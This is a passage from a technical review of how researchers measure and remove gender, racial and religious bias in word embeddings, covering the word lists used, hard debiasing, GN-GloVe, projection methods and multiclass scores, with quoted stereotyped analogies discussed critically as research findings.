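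They also lengthened the lists automatically, with a program that looked up each word's nearest neighbours in an embedding adjusted to favour words of similar meaning over merely related ones. The program added "man", "boy" and "nephew" to the male list, but also "crony" and "own". It added "niece", "girl" and "wife" to the female list, along with "parent", "sire" and "jealously". "Theirs" ended up in both. "Jealously" is the most awkward addition, because it makes a stereotype about women part of the definition of female.

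### Names, continents and places of worship as stand-ins

A first name affects how other people perceive someone's race. Field and colleagues distinguish this "observed race" from the race a person identifies with and the race a person believes others see. Observed race is a reasonable choice for studying discrimination, because an employer reading résumés often has little more than a name from which to infer race. It is less useful for judging how well a system works on text that Black people write. None of the three most common data sources in Field and colleagues' survey captured self-identified race.

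Names also carry information about age and class. The WEAT test for age uses "Tiffany" and "Brad" as young people's names and "Ethel" and "Mortimer" as old people's. "Brad" also appears in both lists of European American names, so its distance from an African American name may partly reflect age. Parents' choice of names also varies with education and income, which makes class hard to separate from race. The age list comes from a 2002 study, and the people named Tiffany and Brad are older now.

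Field and colleagues cite research showing that names common among Black and White American children were not distinctly different before the 1970s. A test based on distinctive names therefore covers some generations better than others. Names from the US census also generalise poorly to Twitter. Because naming conventions differ between countries, some studies of other languages have left out racial bias.

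Word frequency also limits which names can be used. Of the 50 African American names on the list from Greenwald and colleagues, 18 were too rare for Caliskan and colleagues to use with GloVe, so their test leaves out the names the embedding has learned least about.

The race tuples avoid names, but two of the five consist of continents, with "america" and "europe" in the position that "caucasian" or "white" occupies in the others. Americans also include Black and Asian people, and the embeddings came from posts by Americans. The vectors for "africa" and "europe" also differ because of climate, wildlife, currencies and football leagues, so a method that uses the difference between them to measure race will also measure some of these other differences.

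Bolukbasi and colleagues tried another stand-in, projecting occupations onto the difference between "minorities" and "whites". The occupations closest to "whites" included "parliamentarian", "advocate" and "deputy", while those closest to "minorities" included "butler", "footballer" and "socialite". The researchers describe this as a strong racial stereotype. But in news articles, "minorities" can refer to linguistic or religious groups as easily as racial ones, so it is unclear which group the stereotype is about.

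All these choices depend on which races researchers include. According to Field and colleagues, when researchers state the source of their categories, it is most often the US census. The census treats Hispanic as an ethnicity, but surveys suggest that two-thirds of Hispanic people consider it part of their racial background. The tuples from Manzini and colleagues omit Hispanic and Native Americans. Field and colleagues argue that race has no "ground truth" labels, and that reusing the same few categories without justification risks presenting racial divisions as natural.

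The religion tuples list "synagogue", "church" and "mosque" as equivalents in three faiths. The buildings are roughly comparable, but "church" also means an institution, as in "the Catholic Church". Many Protestants have pastors, not priests, and "Christian" is also a first name. In American text, "mosque" may occur more often in foreign news than "church" does, so its vector may reflect geography and war as well as worship.

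A method that edits text instead of vectors relies on the same assumption. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, generated counterfactual sentences for religion by swapping terms such as "church" and "mosque". The swap works for a sentence like "They met outside the church", but it would make "The choir sang carols in the church" describe something that hardly ever happens, even though the sentence would still be grammatical. Swapping "he" and "she" causes this problem much less often.

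### What counts as neutral

Target words are supposed to be neutral, but the ones in the table differ in how they relate to the groups. The gender association of "nurse" largely matches the workforce, as the correlation with labour statistics showed, but Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak point to evidence that text greatly exaggerates the gender imbalance in occupations. Someone who objects only to the exaggeration would want "nurse" to match the workforce, but the two-list method usually assumes that any association is objectionable and that "nurse" should be halfway between "she" and "he".

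"Redneck" and "hillbilly" are derogatory words for White people, and that reference is part of their meaning. Placing "redneck" at an equal distance from "black", "white" and "asian" would make the vector less accurate without making the word less insulting. A program that detects abuse needs to identify whom a slur insults, but it should not treat the name of a group as a sign of abuse. Field and colleagues cite research in which classifiers were more likely to label text as offensive if it contained identity terms such as "black".

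American history gives the association between "slave" and Black people a factual basis, although race is not part of the word's definition. A program for searching historical archives would need this association, but it would be demeaning in a program that describes living people. "Violent" and "greedy" are the clearest examples of words that should be neutral, because they describe character and no religion is part of their meaning.

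A list made up only of negative words would miss some harmful associations. Bolukbasi and colleagues discuss benevolent sexism, in which people credit women with traits such as helpfulness. They point out that even a flattering association can harm women if it displaces others, such as an association with "professional".

#### Neutral by default

Because there are far fewer gender-specific words than neutral ones, Bolukbasi and colleagues listed the gender-specific ones. They used dictionary definitions to identify 218 such words in a vocabulary of 26,377 and treated the remaining 99% as neutral. They then trained a classifier on this list to extend it to the full embedding of 3 million words and phrases, which gave 6,449 gender-specific entries.

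The classifier was right well over 99% of the time, but a program that labelled every word neutral would also have scored about 99%. The classifier scored 95% on a measure that gives gendered and neutral words equal weight, and 0.63 out of 1 on the F-score, which combines the share of gendered words it finds with the share of its finds that are correct. Debiasing removes part of a gendered word's meaning if the classifier overlooks the word, and leaves a stereotype in place if the classifier marks a stereotyped word as gender-specific. The team says that the choice of words should ideally depend on the application.

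People disagree about individual cases too. Bolukbasi and colleagues used a program to generate 150 analogies to she/he and asked ten US crowd workers to rate each one. At least five workers rated 72 of the analogies as appropriate, including convent/monastery, and at least five rated 29 as stereotypical, including sewing/carpentry, cupcakes/pizzas and feminism/conservatism. Up to half of the workers could therefore have disagreed with any of these labels.

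Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak object that Manzini and colleagues had no neutral words for comparison, so a reader cannot tell whether "greedy" is unusually close to "rabbi" or only as close as most words are. They therefore compiled one list of words that they intuitively considered neutral, such as "hamburger" and "clock", and another of ordinary human activities and surroundings, such as "breakfast" and "walk". Adding a control group is a clear improvement, but the neutral list also contains "eid", "epistles" and "parable", which are hardly neutral in a study of religion, and "billy" and "allie", which are first names. The list has a couple of hundred words, so these few may not change the averages much, but they show how hard it is to choose neutral words by intuition.

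#### Remove the association or correct the decision

The main reason to change the vectors is that people reuse them widely. A developer who downloads an embedding for a search engine may never check it for stereotypes, and Bolukbasi and colleagues worry that each such system could amplify them. Correcting the embedding once would protect every system that uses it. They also answer the objection that one should change society instead of its word vectors by arguing that less biased computer systems could help reduce bias in society in a small way, and that machine learning should at least avoid making it worse.

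Caliskan and colleagues prefer to intervene later, when a system acts on what it has learned. They recommend an "explicit characterization of acceptable behavior", meaning developers should specify what the system may and may not do. Developers could impose a mathematical definition of non-discrimination on its decisions, or combine what it has learned from text with a separate set of explicit rules. In the preprint, they argued that debiasing changes how a system perceives the world instead of how it acts, and described this as "fairness through blindness". They warned that prejudice can return through words that correlate with the deleted information, and that a fixed correction to the vectors is hard to keep up to date because society's idea of what is prejudiced changes over time.

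One experiment in the survey by Field and colleagues supports the warning about correlated words. When researchers removed names, pronouns and other overt signs of gender from biographies, a program that predicted people's occupations still performed differently for men and women. But correcting the decision requires someone who knows what the decision is and has control over it. The company that ranks the résumés meets this requirement, while the team that publishes an embedding for anyone to download does not. This makes the two positions easier to reconcile. A publisher could release both versions of an embedding, and whoever builds the final system would still have to test what it does.

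In 2020, Su Lin Blodgett, who also co-wrote the survey of race, and other colleagues had made the more basic demand that researchers who call a system biased state which of its behaviours are harmful, how, and to whom. An association between "nurse" and "she" can lead to different harms. If a résumé search ranks a man lower for a nursing job, he loses an opportunity. A translation program may harm women in general by repeating a stereotype. Caliskan and colleagues found that Google Translate turned two Turkish sentences with the same gender-neutral pronoun into "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse".

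The remedies also differ. The translation program could show both pronouns without changing the vectors, while the résumé search would need a check on how it ranks equally qualified applicants. A low WEAT score would not show that either problem was fixed. The demand also helps researchers choose target words, because a word belongs on the list if its association with a group would cause the harm they have named.

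### People the opposed lists leave out

The gender lists from Manzini and colleagues contain only male and female words. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak reuse the lists but state that they do not endorse the omission of non-binary categories. Adding a few words would not fully solve the problem. A method that measures gender on a line from "he" to "she" has no separate position for words associated with non-binary people, because the middle of the line already stands for "neutral". The pronoun "they" would not represent non-binary people well because it usually refers to several people, and a static embedding has only one vector for its singular and plural uses.

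Lists that cover one division at a time, such as gender or race, also miss combinations. The WEAT test of careers and family uses eight male and eight female names, such as "Greg" and "Donna". Four of the sixteen also appear in the lists of European American names, and none appear in the lists of African American names. A strong result for these names therefore does not show that text associates the African American name "Latonya" with family in the same way. The race tests include Black women's names but average them with Black men's names, which would obscure a prejudice directed mainly at one sex.

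Field and colleagues found ten papers that used explicit terms such as "Black woman", often in a template like "I am a ___". Such terms let researchers study the combination in models that read whole phrases, but a static embedding with vectors only for single words has no vector for "Black woman". Guo and Caliskan developed a test for combined groups in 2021, which Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak describe as a generalisation of WEAT for contextual embeddings. It calculates effect sizes for the same words in many contexts and combines them in a weighted mean. Researchers can use it to test groups such as Black women separately, but they still have to decide which combinations to examine, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly as categories are added.

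Languages with grammatical gender raise a further difficulty, which Bolukbasi and colleagues left to future work. In Spanish, "enfermera" is a female nurse and "enfermero" a male one, so there is no single word for "nurse" that could be neutral. "Mesa" ("table") is grammatically feminine but involves no stereotype. A list of target words translated from English would therefore mix up grammatical gender and prejudice.

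English-language lists also follow the social divisions of the United States, and the usual ones leave out caste. For Indian languages, Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025), in *BhashaKritika*, compiled WEAT lists by hand for gender, caste, race, religion, and regional or linguistic identity, with 18 to 20 terms in each set. They made the lists to check a collection of 540 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of computer-generated text in ten Indian languages, meant for training language models. They trained static embeddings on the Hindi part and ran WEAT separately for each style of writing. The effect sizes for caste ranged from 0.56 to 1.09 and were highest in text that a model had written in the voice of an invented person. For religion, where the lists contrast Hindus and Muslims, the effect size reached 1.73 in how-to articles.

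Manoj and colleagues also tried to reduce the religious bias in textbook-style Hindi. For each religious term, they replaced about 20 stereotypical passages with new ones that reversed the pattern, associating Islam with positive qualities and Hinduism with negative ones. The effect size fell only slightly, from 1.34 to 1.29. The method also reveals a weakness in WEAT's idea of neutrality. Because WEAT measures a difference between groups, an embedding scores zero whether it associates neither religion with violence or both equally.

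### Doing without hand-made lists

Since people can only list the stereotypes they already know of, some researchers have tried to find biased words automatically. Swinger and colleagues had a program sort first names into clusters according to their vectors, sort ordinary words into topics, and report which clusters of names were unusually close to which words. With this method, nobody has to decide in advance which groups or occupations matter. But the groups consist of first names, so there is the same uncertainty about age, class and nationality. People also still have to judge which associations are offensive.

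For languages without word lists, Lauscher and colleagues aligned the language's embedding with the English one and then applied the correction they had learned from English words. This avoids compiling a new list, but it can only transfer the divisions and stereotypes that someone specified in English, so it would not have identified caste as a division to correct for.

Kaneko and Bollegala proposed a way to debias using dictionary definitions instead of lists of groups or stereotypes. A definition of "nurse" mentions caring for the sick but not women, while a definition of "waitress" does mention women. The method trains a program to produce a new vector for each word. The new vector must preserve the information in the original, agree with the word's definition, and avoid the part of the original that the definition does not account for. The first and third requirements conflict because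 much of what a vector contains is useful knowledge that no definition mentions, so the training has to balance them.

Using dictionary definitions to decide which words should be neutral replaces the researcher's judgement with the lexicographers'. For many words this is an improvement, because lexicographers have considered each word individually, and a definition of "terrorist" does not normally mention a religion. But definitions can contain the prejudices of their time, and dictionaries cover some kinds of word much better than others. An ordinary dictionary has entries for "mosque" and "imam" but not for "Latonya" or "Brad", so it offers little guidance on the names used in much of the research on race.

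## Removing gender from the target words

Many methods for removing gender from word vectors build on hard debiasing, which Bolukbasi and colleagues published in 2016. It is meant to put "nurse" at the same distance from "she" as from "he" while keeping "father" close to "man" and preserving other relationships between words. It modifies an existing embedding instead of training a new one. The method finds the direction in which male and female words differ, sorts the vocabulary into gender-specific and neutral words, subtracts the gender direction from the neutral words, and adjusts pairs such as "she" and "he" so that they differ only in gender.

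### Finding the gender direction

The difference between "she" and "he" could serve as the gender direction, but every pair of words has its quirks. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined their ten pairs with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. For each pair, the program calculates the midpoint μ and subtracts it from both words, which leaves only what distinguishes the two. It then adds up the results in a matrix:

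$$C=\sum_i\sum_{w\in D_i}\frac{(w-\mu_i)^T(w-\mu_i)}{|D_i|}$$

Here *Dᵢ* is the *i*th pair, and |D| is the number of words in it. The gender direction *g* is the first principal component of this matrix, scaled to length 1.

As an invented example, suppose two pairs have the differences (1, 0.3, 0) and (1, −0.3, 0). The first numbers are the same and the second numbers have opposite signs, so the first component is (1, 0, 0), which accounts for 2 / 2.18, or 92%, of the variation. The program has to subtract each pair's midpoint separately. Subtracting the average difference across all pairs would instead remove what the pairs have in common and give (0, 1, 0) as the gender direction.

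In the Google News embedding, a single direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten pairs. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) repeated the analysis with the static embeddings GloVe, word2vec and FastText. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variation and the first five for nearly 80%, so the pairs also differ in ways that one direction does not capture.

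To measure how much gender the neutral words carry, Bolukbasi and colleagues defined direct bias, which averages the words' cosines with *g* and ignores the sign:

$$\text{DirectBias}_c=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}|\cos(w,g)|^c$$

*N* is the set of neutral words, and *c* sets how strict the measure is. With *c* = 1, the 327 occupations tested scored 0.08. With *c* = 0, a word with any gender component would count in full, a strictness that might suit a college admissions system.

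Kresin and colleagues found that removing the first component brought direct bias close to zero in all three embeddings. Removing further components hardly reduced it, but moved the vectors more and changed more of the words' nearest neighbours. This supports using one direction, although the result follows partly from the definition of direct bias, which is itself a projection on a gender direction. WEAT scores did not fall in the same way, an early sign that some stereotypes remain after the removal.

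### Separating the gender-specific words

The program also has to determine which words to change. To compile their seed list of 218 gender-specific words, Bolukbasi and colleagues searched WordNet, an electronic dictionary, for definitions containing words such as "female", "son" or "husband", and then checked the results by hand. They rejected "mating", for example, because the word itself is not gender-specific, even though its definition mentions a sex. They treated doubtful words as neutral, along with all words for clothing, including "vest", which WordNet defines as a men's undergarment.

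The classifier that extended the list to the full vocabulary was a linear support vector machine. It fits a flat boundary in the vector space to separate the gender-specific words from the neutral ones.

### Neutralising and equalising

Neutralising subtracts a word's projection on the gender direction and rescales the remainder to length 1:

$$w_{new}=\frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{|w-(w\cdot g)\,g|}$$

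Suppose *g* is (1, 0, 0), pointing towards the male words, and "nurse" is (−0.30, 0.80, 0.52). Their dot product is −0.30, so the projection is (−0.30, 0, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.80, 0.52), which has length 0.954. Dividing by that length gives (0, 0.838, 0.545).

"Nurse" now has no gender component, but it may still be closer to one pronoun than to the other. If "he" is (0.60, 0.80, 0) and "she" is (−0.80, 0.36, 0.48), the two differ in their second and third numbers as well as in gender. Equalising removes these other differences. For a pair with midpoint μ, let ν be the part of μ that remains after subtracting its projection on *g*. Each word *w* in the pair then becomes:

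$$w_{new}=\nu+\sqrt{1-|\nu|^2}\;\frac{w_g-\mu_g}{|w_g-\mu_g|}$$

The subscript *g* marks projection onto the gender direction. The fraction is *g* for the male word and −*g* for the female word. In the example, ν is (0, 0.58, 0.24), so "he" becomes (0.778, 0.58, 0.24) and "she" becomes (−0.778, 0.58, 0.24). The table shows how the cosines of "nurse" change.

| | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" |
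|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| After neutralising "nurse" | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| After equalising "he" and "she" | 0.62 | 0.62 |

In this example, neutralising alone would make "nurse" a slightly male word. In a realistic case from Bolukbasi and colleagues, "babysit" is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and the gap is larger than for other male/female pairs. Removing the shared gender direction would not close this gap, but equalising "grandmother" and "grandfather" would.

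The formula subtracts the midpoint's projection because both words in some pairs lie on the same side of the gender direction. In the Google News embedding, both "male" and "female" have a female projection, perhaps because journalists write "male nurse" but rarely "male soldier". Without the subtraction, the two words would get identical vectors.

Equalising also removes legitimate differences. A language model could no longer use the embeddings to rate "grandfather a regulation" as more likely than "grandmother a regulation". A more serious example is the pair prostate cancer and ovarian cancer, one of the 52 pairs to equalise in WEFE's *Bias Mitigation (Debias)*, the guide to an open-source toolkit that distributes the original word lists. After equalising, every neutral word, including the name of any drug or test, is equally close to both diseases.

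### The soft variant

Bolukbasi and colleagues also proposed soft debiasing, which trades some of the removal for a smaller change to the embedding. It looks for one linear transformation *T*, to be applied to every word, that minimises:

$$\|(TW)^T(TW)-W^TW\|_F^2+\lambda\,\|(TN)^T(TB)\|_F^2$$

*W* contains all the word vectors, *N* the neutral ones and *B* the gender direction. The bars with the subscript *F* stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The first term grows when dot products between words change, and the second grows when neutral words have a gender component. The number λ, which the team set to 0.2, balances the two terms.

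A large λ does not give the same result as neutralising, although they write that it does. *T* applies to every word, and the tens of thousands of neutral vectors span all 300 dimensions, so the second term can reach zero only if *T* deletes the gender direction. This would remove the gender from "mother" as well as "nurse".

### What the crowd workers judged

To test the result, Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated their crowd-worker ratings of she/he analogies with the debiased embeddings. The program that generated the analogies scored each pair of words *x* and *y* by

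$$\cos(\text{she}-\text{he},\;x-y)$$

and considered only pairs of words that were fairly close together. In the original embedding, a majority of workers considered 19% of the 150 highest-scoring pairs stereotypical. After hard debiasing the figure was 6%, while the number of appropriate pairs stayed about the same. Soft debiasing removed fewer stereotypes. (The paper defines a majority as five or more workers, but its table of ratings gives these percentages only for six or more. With five, they would be 25% and 9%.)

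The fall is less informative than it looks. After equalising, the difference between "she" and "he" lies entirely along the gender direction, and the difference between two neutralised words has no component in that direction, so any such pair scores exactly zero. Pairs such as nurse/surgeon therefore could not have appeared in the second list, whatever other stereotypes the embedding still contained. Every pair that did appear includes at least one word from the gender-specific list, which explains odd pairs such as elephant/lion, since "lion" is on the list.

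Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) argue in *Fair is Better than Sensational* that the way researchers have used analogies to test for bias has exaggerated some biases and may have hidden others.

The embedding kept its general quality on standard benchmarks. Its score for solving analogies stayed at 57.0, and its agreement with human ratings of word similarity changed from 54.5 to 54.1 on one test and from 62.3 to 62.4 on another.

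### Words on the wrong list

The pairs that workers still considered stereotypical after hard debiasing include hostess/bartender, ballerina/dancer and maid/housekeeper. "Hostess", "ballerina" and "maid" are all on the gender-specific list, so the program never changed them. Kaneko and Bollegala (2019), in *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, point out that hard debiasing leaves unchanged any stereotyped word that the classifier wrongly marks as gender-specific. For example, "socialite" is on the full list that WEFE prints, although it had the fifth most female projection of all the occupations. The list also includes "chocolate_eclair", which is a mistake by the classifier.

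A word that the program wrongly treats as neutral loses part of its meaning. The seed list included "beard" but not "mustache", so "beard" stayed male and "mustache" became neutral. The debiased embedding produced the analogy that "mustache" is to "she" as "beard" is to "he". In *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) object that hard debiasing removes gender information needed in medicine and social science. Kaneko and Bollegala add that a commercial recommendation system benefits from associating "bikini" with women.

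More careful sorting would help with "chocolate_eclair" and "mustache" but not with "maid" or "hostess". Those words refer to women and also carry a stereotype about women's work, but hard debiasing either keeps or removes a word's entire gender component.

### Other ways of handling the lists

#### Confining gender to one number

Zhao and colleagues built gender-neutral GloVe (GN-GloVe), which separates gender from other information while the embedding is being trained. It reserves one number in each vector, written *w* with the superscript (*g*), for gender. The remaining numbers, with the superscript (*a*), should be free of it. Training minimises three terms:

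$$J=J_G+\lambda_d J_D+\lambda_e J_E$$

$$J_D=-\left|\sum_{w\in M}w^{(g)}-\sum_{w\in F}w^{(g)}\right|,\qquad J_E=\sum_{w\in N}\left(v_g\cdot w^{(a)}\right)^2$$

The first term is GloVe's usual objective. The second pushes male words (*M*) and female words (*F*) apart on the reserved number. The third penalises neutral words (*N*) for any gender left in the other numbers. In this term, *v* with the subscript *g* is the average difference between male and female words. The method needs no separate classifier, but it relies on dictionary definitions to sort words into the three sets.

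Storing gender in a reserved number lets users decide later whether to keep it. A medical researcher can keep the number, and someone building a résumé search can delete it. Zhao and colleagues tested this in a program that works out which person a pronoun refers to. With ordinary GloVe vectors, the program scored 30.2 points higher on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes than on sentences that contradict them. The gap was 20.5 points with GN-GloVe and 16.1 after they deleted the reserved number. Hard debiasing did about as well, with a gap of 15.7 points, and doesn't require training a new embedding.

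#### Four lists instead of two

Kaneko and Bollegala's gender-preserving debiasing starts from a finished embedding and uses separate lists of feminine words (223), masculine words (223), neutral words (1,031) and stereotyped occupations (166). They trained a neural network called an autoencoder, which converts each vector into a new one and then tries to reconstruct the original from it. The training minimises a weighted sum:

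$$L=\alpha_1 P_{\text{fem}}+\alpha_2 P_{\text{masc}}+\alpha_3 P_{\text{gender}}+\alpha_4 P_{\text{rebuild}}$$

The terms labelled "fem" and "masc" keep feminine and masculine words recognisable as such. The term labelled "gender" applies the same penalty to neutral and stereotyped words for any gender component, and the term labelled "rebuild" penalises errors in the reconstruction. The reconstruction term has a weight of 1.0, and each of the other terms has a weight of 0.0001. The word lists together contain only about 1,600 of the embedding's 322,636 words, so the network has to generalise to the rest.

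Both teams used SemBias, a set of 440 questions by Zhao and colleagues. Each question offers four word pairs, and the program picks the one most similar to he/she. One pair differs in gender by definition (waiter/waitress), one is a stereotype (doctor/nurse), and two are unrelated to gender (dog/cat). The table shows the percentage of each choice for each embedding. Most of the definitional pairs were also used to train GN-GloVe, so the last column gives the results for 40 questions whose definitional pairs were not.

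| Embedding | Definition | Stereotype | Unrelated | Definition, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 80.2 | 10.9 | 8.9 | 57.5 |
| Hard debiasing | 84.1 | 6.4 | 9.5 | 25.0 |
| GN-GloVe | 97.7 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 75.0 |
| Autoencoder without debiasing | 82.7 | 8.2 | 9.1 | 62.5 |
| Gender-preserving, from GloVe | 84.3 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 65.0 |
| Gender-preserving, from GN-GloVe | 98.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 82.5 |

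(Kaneko and Bollegala print the stereotype and unrelated figures for hard debiasing the other way round. The table follows Zhao and colleagues.)

GN-GloVe clearly distinguishes definitions from stereotypes better than hard debiasing does. Hard debiasing did very badly on the new pairs, perhaps because its classifier had labeled some of those words as neutral. The case for gender-preserving debiasing is weaker, because it reduced the choice of stereotypes from GloVe's 10.9% to 8.0%, while an autoencoder with no debiasing terms reached 8.2%.

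#### No list of neutral words

In *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, Dev and Phillips (2019) use linear projection to subtract the gender direction from every word, including "she" and "he", so they don't have to sort words into those that are gendered by definition and those that aren't. This reduces a 300-dimensional embedding to 299 dimensions and makes the two pronouns nearly synonymous. The method suits applications that don't need gender, but it removes the gender meaning that hard debiasing tries to keep in words gendered by definition.

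They also obtained the direction without matched pairs, by averaging the vectors of the ten most common unambiguous male names, doing the same for female names, and subtracting one average from the other. The result had a cosine of 0.81 with the direction from gendered word pairs. The approach was attractive for race because names are also available for groups that have no equivalent of she/he.

Dev and Phillips conclude that linear projection works better than hard debiasing, but two of their tests favour it almost by design. One correlates occupations' ranking by closeness to male words with their ranking by closeness to female words. Hard debiasing scored 0.917 and linear projection 0.996. Once linear projection has given the male and female words nearly the same vectors, the two rankings can hardly differ. The other test checks whether "man is to woman as doctor is to" leads to a plural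 or synonym of "doctor", which is also easier if "man" and "woman" have almost identical vectors.

Hard debiasing and linear projection performed about equally on WEAT with career and family words. Hard debiasing reduced the effect size from 1.62 to 1.22. Linear projection reduced it to 1.23 when the gender direction came from word pairs and to 1.22 when it came from names.

Dev and Phillips also report that hard debiasing lowered agreement with human similarity ratings from 0.637 to 0.537, while linear projection lowered it only to 0.627. Bolukbasi and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues found that hard debiasing lowered scores on the same kind of test by less than one percentage point, so the larger loss may come from how Dev and Phillips applied the method.

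Partial projection removes only part of the gender component from some words. It gave nearly the same results as full projection. *OSCaR* (2020) instead uses one direction for gender and another for occupations. It rotates vectors within the plane of these two directions until the directions are at right angles, and leaves everything outside the plane unchanged. Gender stays in the embedding but no longer overlaps with the occupation direction.

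### What researchers still use

Subtracting a projection remains common, often with changes that address the problem of the lists. In *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding*, Sugino and Itoh (2025) applied hard debiasing to Japanese word vectors but multiplied the projection by a number between 0 and 1 before subtracting it. Users can set this number separately for each category of words after seeing how much meaning the subtraction removes. This loss differed greatly among the five categories tested. *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package for language models, includes the same basic subtraction for whole sentences.

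Dev and Phillips's methods are also still in use. *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings* (Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) applies linear and partial projection to three static embeddings, but reverses the roles of the two lists. It derives directions from words for warmth and competence, such as "sociable" and "unsociable", and subtracts them from words for gender and race. This avoids finding a separate direction for each group.

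For newer models, researchers often use LEACE, a 2023 method that learns from vectors labelled by group instead of from word pairs. It rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the direction correlated with the label, and reverses the rescaling. Afterwards, no linear classifier can predict the label from the vectors better than it could without them. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses LEACE as its main method for removing a concept everywhere, and *MANCE* (2026) uses it as a baseline for removing gender from biographies while preserving information about profession. Like linear projection, LEACE changes every vector and needs no list of neutral words.

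*MANCE* also includes an older method, INLP, which repeatedly trains a classifier to detect gender and removes the direction the classifier uses. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) applies a similar subtraction to models that combine images and text, and warns that stronger removal can damage other meanings.

Removing gender from every vector again raises the objection that words lose meaning. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) criticises early projection methods for applying the same fixed correction to every word, even where gender is essential because a noun refers to a particular person. The criticism applies to linear projection but only partly to hard debiasing, which does not remove gender from the words on its gender-specific list.

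GN-GloVe and gender-preserving debiasing are now used mainly for comparison. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025), for example, discusses GN-GloVe as earlier work. GN-GloVe cannot correct an existing embedding, so using it requires training a new one from the original text.

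## Extending the method to race and religion

Hard debiasing removes a single direction, which is enough to describe the difference between two groups. Studies of race and religion usually compare at least three groups, so researchers had to generalise both the removal step and the score used to check it.

### Why one direction is not enough

Two points lie on a line, so one direction is enough to describe the difference between "he" and "she". "Synagogue", "church" and "mosque" form a triangle, so describing their differences takes two directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after subtracting the average of the three, "church" is at (1, 0), "synagogue" at (−0.5, 0.87) and "mosque" at (−0.5, −0.87), and that "violent" has the components (−0.1, −0.2) in the same plane. The table gives the dot product of "violent" with each word.

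| | church | synagogue | mosque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.10 | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| After removing the first direction | 0 | −0.17 | 0.17 |
| After removing both directions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the first direction makes "violent" neutral towards "church", but "violent" is still closer to "mosque" than to "synagogue".

Equalising along one direction would do more damage. It places the words in a set at the same distance from a shared centre, but only two points on a line are at a given distance from that centre. In a set of three words, two would therefore get identical vectors, so "mosque" and "synagogue" might become indistinguishable.

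Treating one pair of groups at a time also leaves out other groups. *GRADIEND* (2025), a method that edits a language model's weights, works this way. Its Black/White version does not target Asian people, so it could not remove all racial bias even if it worked perfectly on that pair.

### The multiclass bias subspace

Manzini and colleagues replaced the gender direction with a subspace of several directions. For each tuple of attribute words, such as synagogue/church/mosque, their method subtracts the tuple's mean from every word in it. It then pools the remainders from all the tuples and runs principal component analysis on them:

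$$B=\mathrm{PCA}_k\left(\bigcup_{i=1}^{n}\bigcup_{w\in D_i}(w-\mu_i)\right)$$

Here *Dᵢ* is the *i*th tuple, *μᵢ* is its mean, and *B* consists of the first *k* components. If the tuples are male/female pairs and *k* is 1, the result is the gender direction from hard debiasing. The tuples can have different lengths. Researchers can choose *k* by checking how much of the variation each component accounts for, or by setting a threshold.

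A word's projection on the subspace is the sum of its projections on the *k* directions:

$$w_B=\sum_{j=1}^{k}(w\cdot b_j)\,b_j$$

Neutralising and equalising then work as they do for gender, except that they use this projection instead of the projection onto a single direction. Afterwards, a neutral word has the same cosine with all three places of worship. This is harder for race because "asian" appears in three tuples. The formula gives it a different vector in each tuple, but the embedding can store only one.

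Manzini and colleagues trained word2vec embeddings on about 56 million sentences from Reddit. To look for stereotypes, they trained five embeddings on the same text and kept only the analogies that appeared in all five. One analogy matched "black" with "homeless" and "caucasian" with "servicemen", and another matched "jew" with "greedy" and "muslim" with "powerless".

The analogy in the title of "Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police" does not carry over well to other text. Schlender and Spanakis scored it at 0.07 in the Google News embedding, compared with 0.38 for cat/kitten and dog/puppy. Matching "Christian" with "judgemental" and "Muslim" with "terrorist" scored 0.25, almost as high as Muslim/Islam and Christian/Christianity at 0.27. But matching "Christian" with "conservative" and "Muslim" with "liberal" also scored 0.18, although "liberal" comes from the list of stereotypes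 about Jews. A high score is therefore weak evidence for the particular stereotype a researcher has in mind.

### One score for several groups

WEAT compares two groups, so Manzini and colleagues proposed the mean average cosine similarity (MAC) for three or more. If *G* contains the attribute words for all the groups and *S₁* to *Sₘ* are the lists of stereotypes, one list per group, then:

$$\text{MAC}=\frac{1}{|G|\,m}\sum_{g\in G}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\operatorname{mean}_{s\in S_j}\left[1-\cos(g,s)\right]$$

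Despite its name, MAC averages cosine distances, which are 1 minus the cosine. The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite vectors. Manzini and colleagues treat 1 as the ideal, and they report these scores:

| | Before debiasing | Hard debiasing | Soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.700 | 0.747 |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.985 |
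| Religion | 0.859 | 0.934 | 0.894 |

All six scores moved towards 1, and the changes were statistically significant. The team concluded that the method reduces bias. Soft debiasing raised the score more for gender and race, while hard debiasing raised it more for religion.

The rows are hard to compare. After soft debiasing, gender still scores 0.747, which would make it far more biased than race was before any debiasing. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's analysis of the same Reddit vectors suggests a reason. Gender words were at a distance of about 0.6 from occupations stereotyped for their own gender, about as far from those stereotyped for the other gender, and about 0.9 from neutral words. "Uncle" and "librarian" may be close because both refer to people, regardless of the stereotype.

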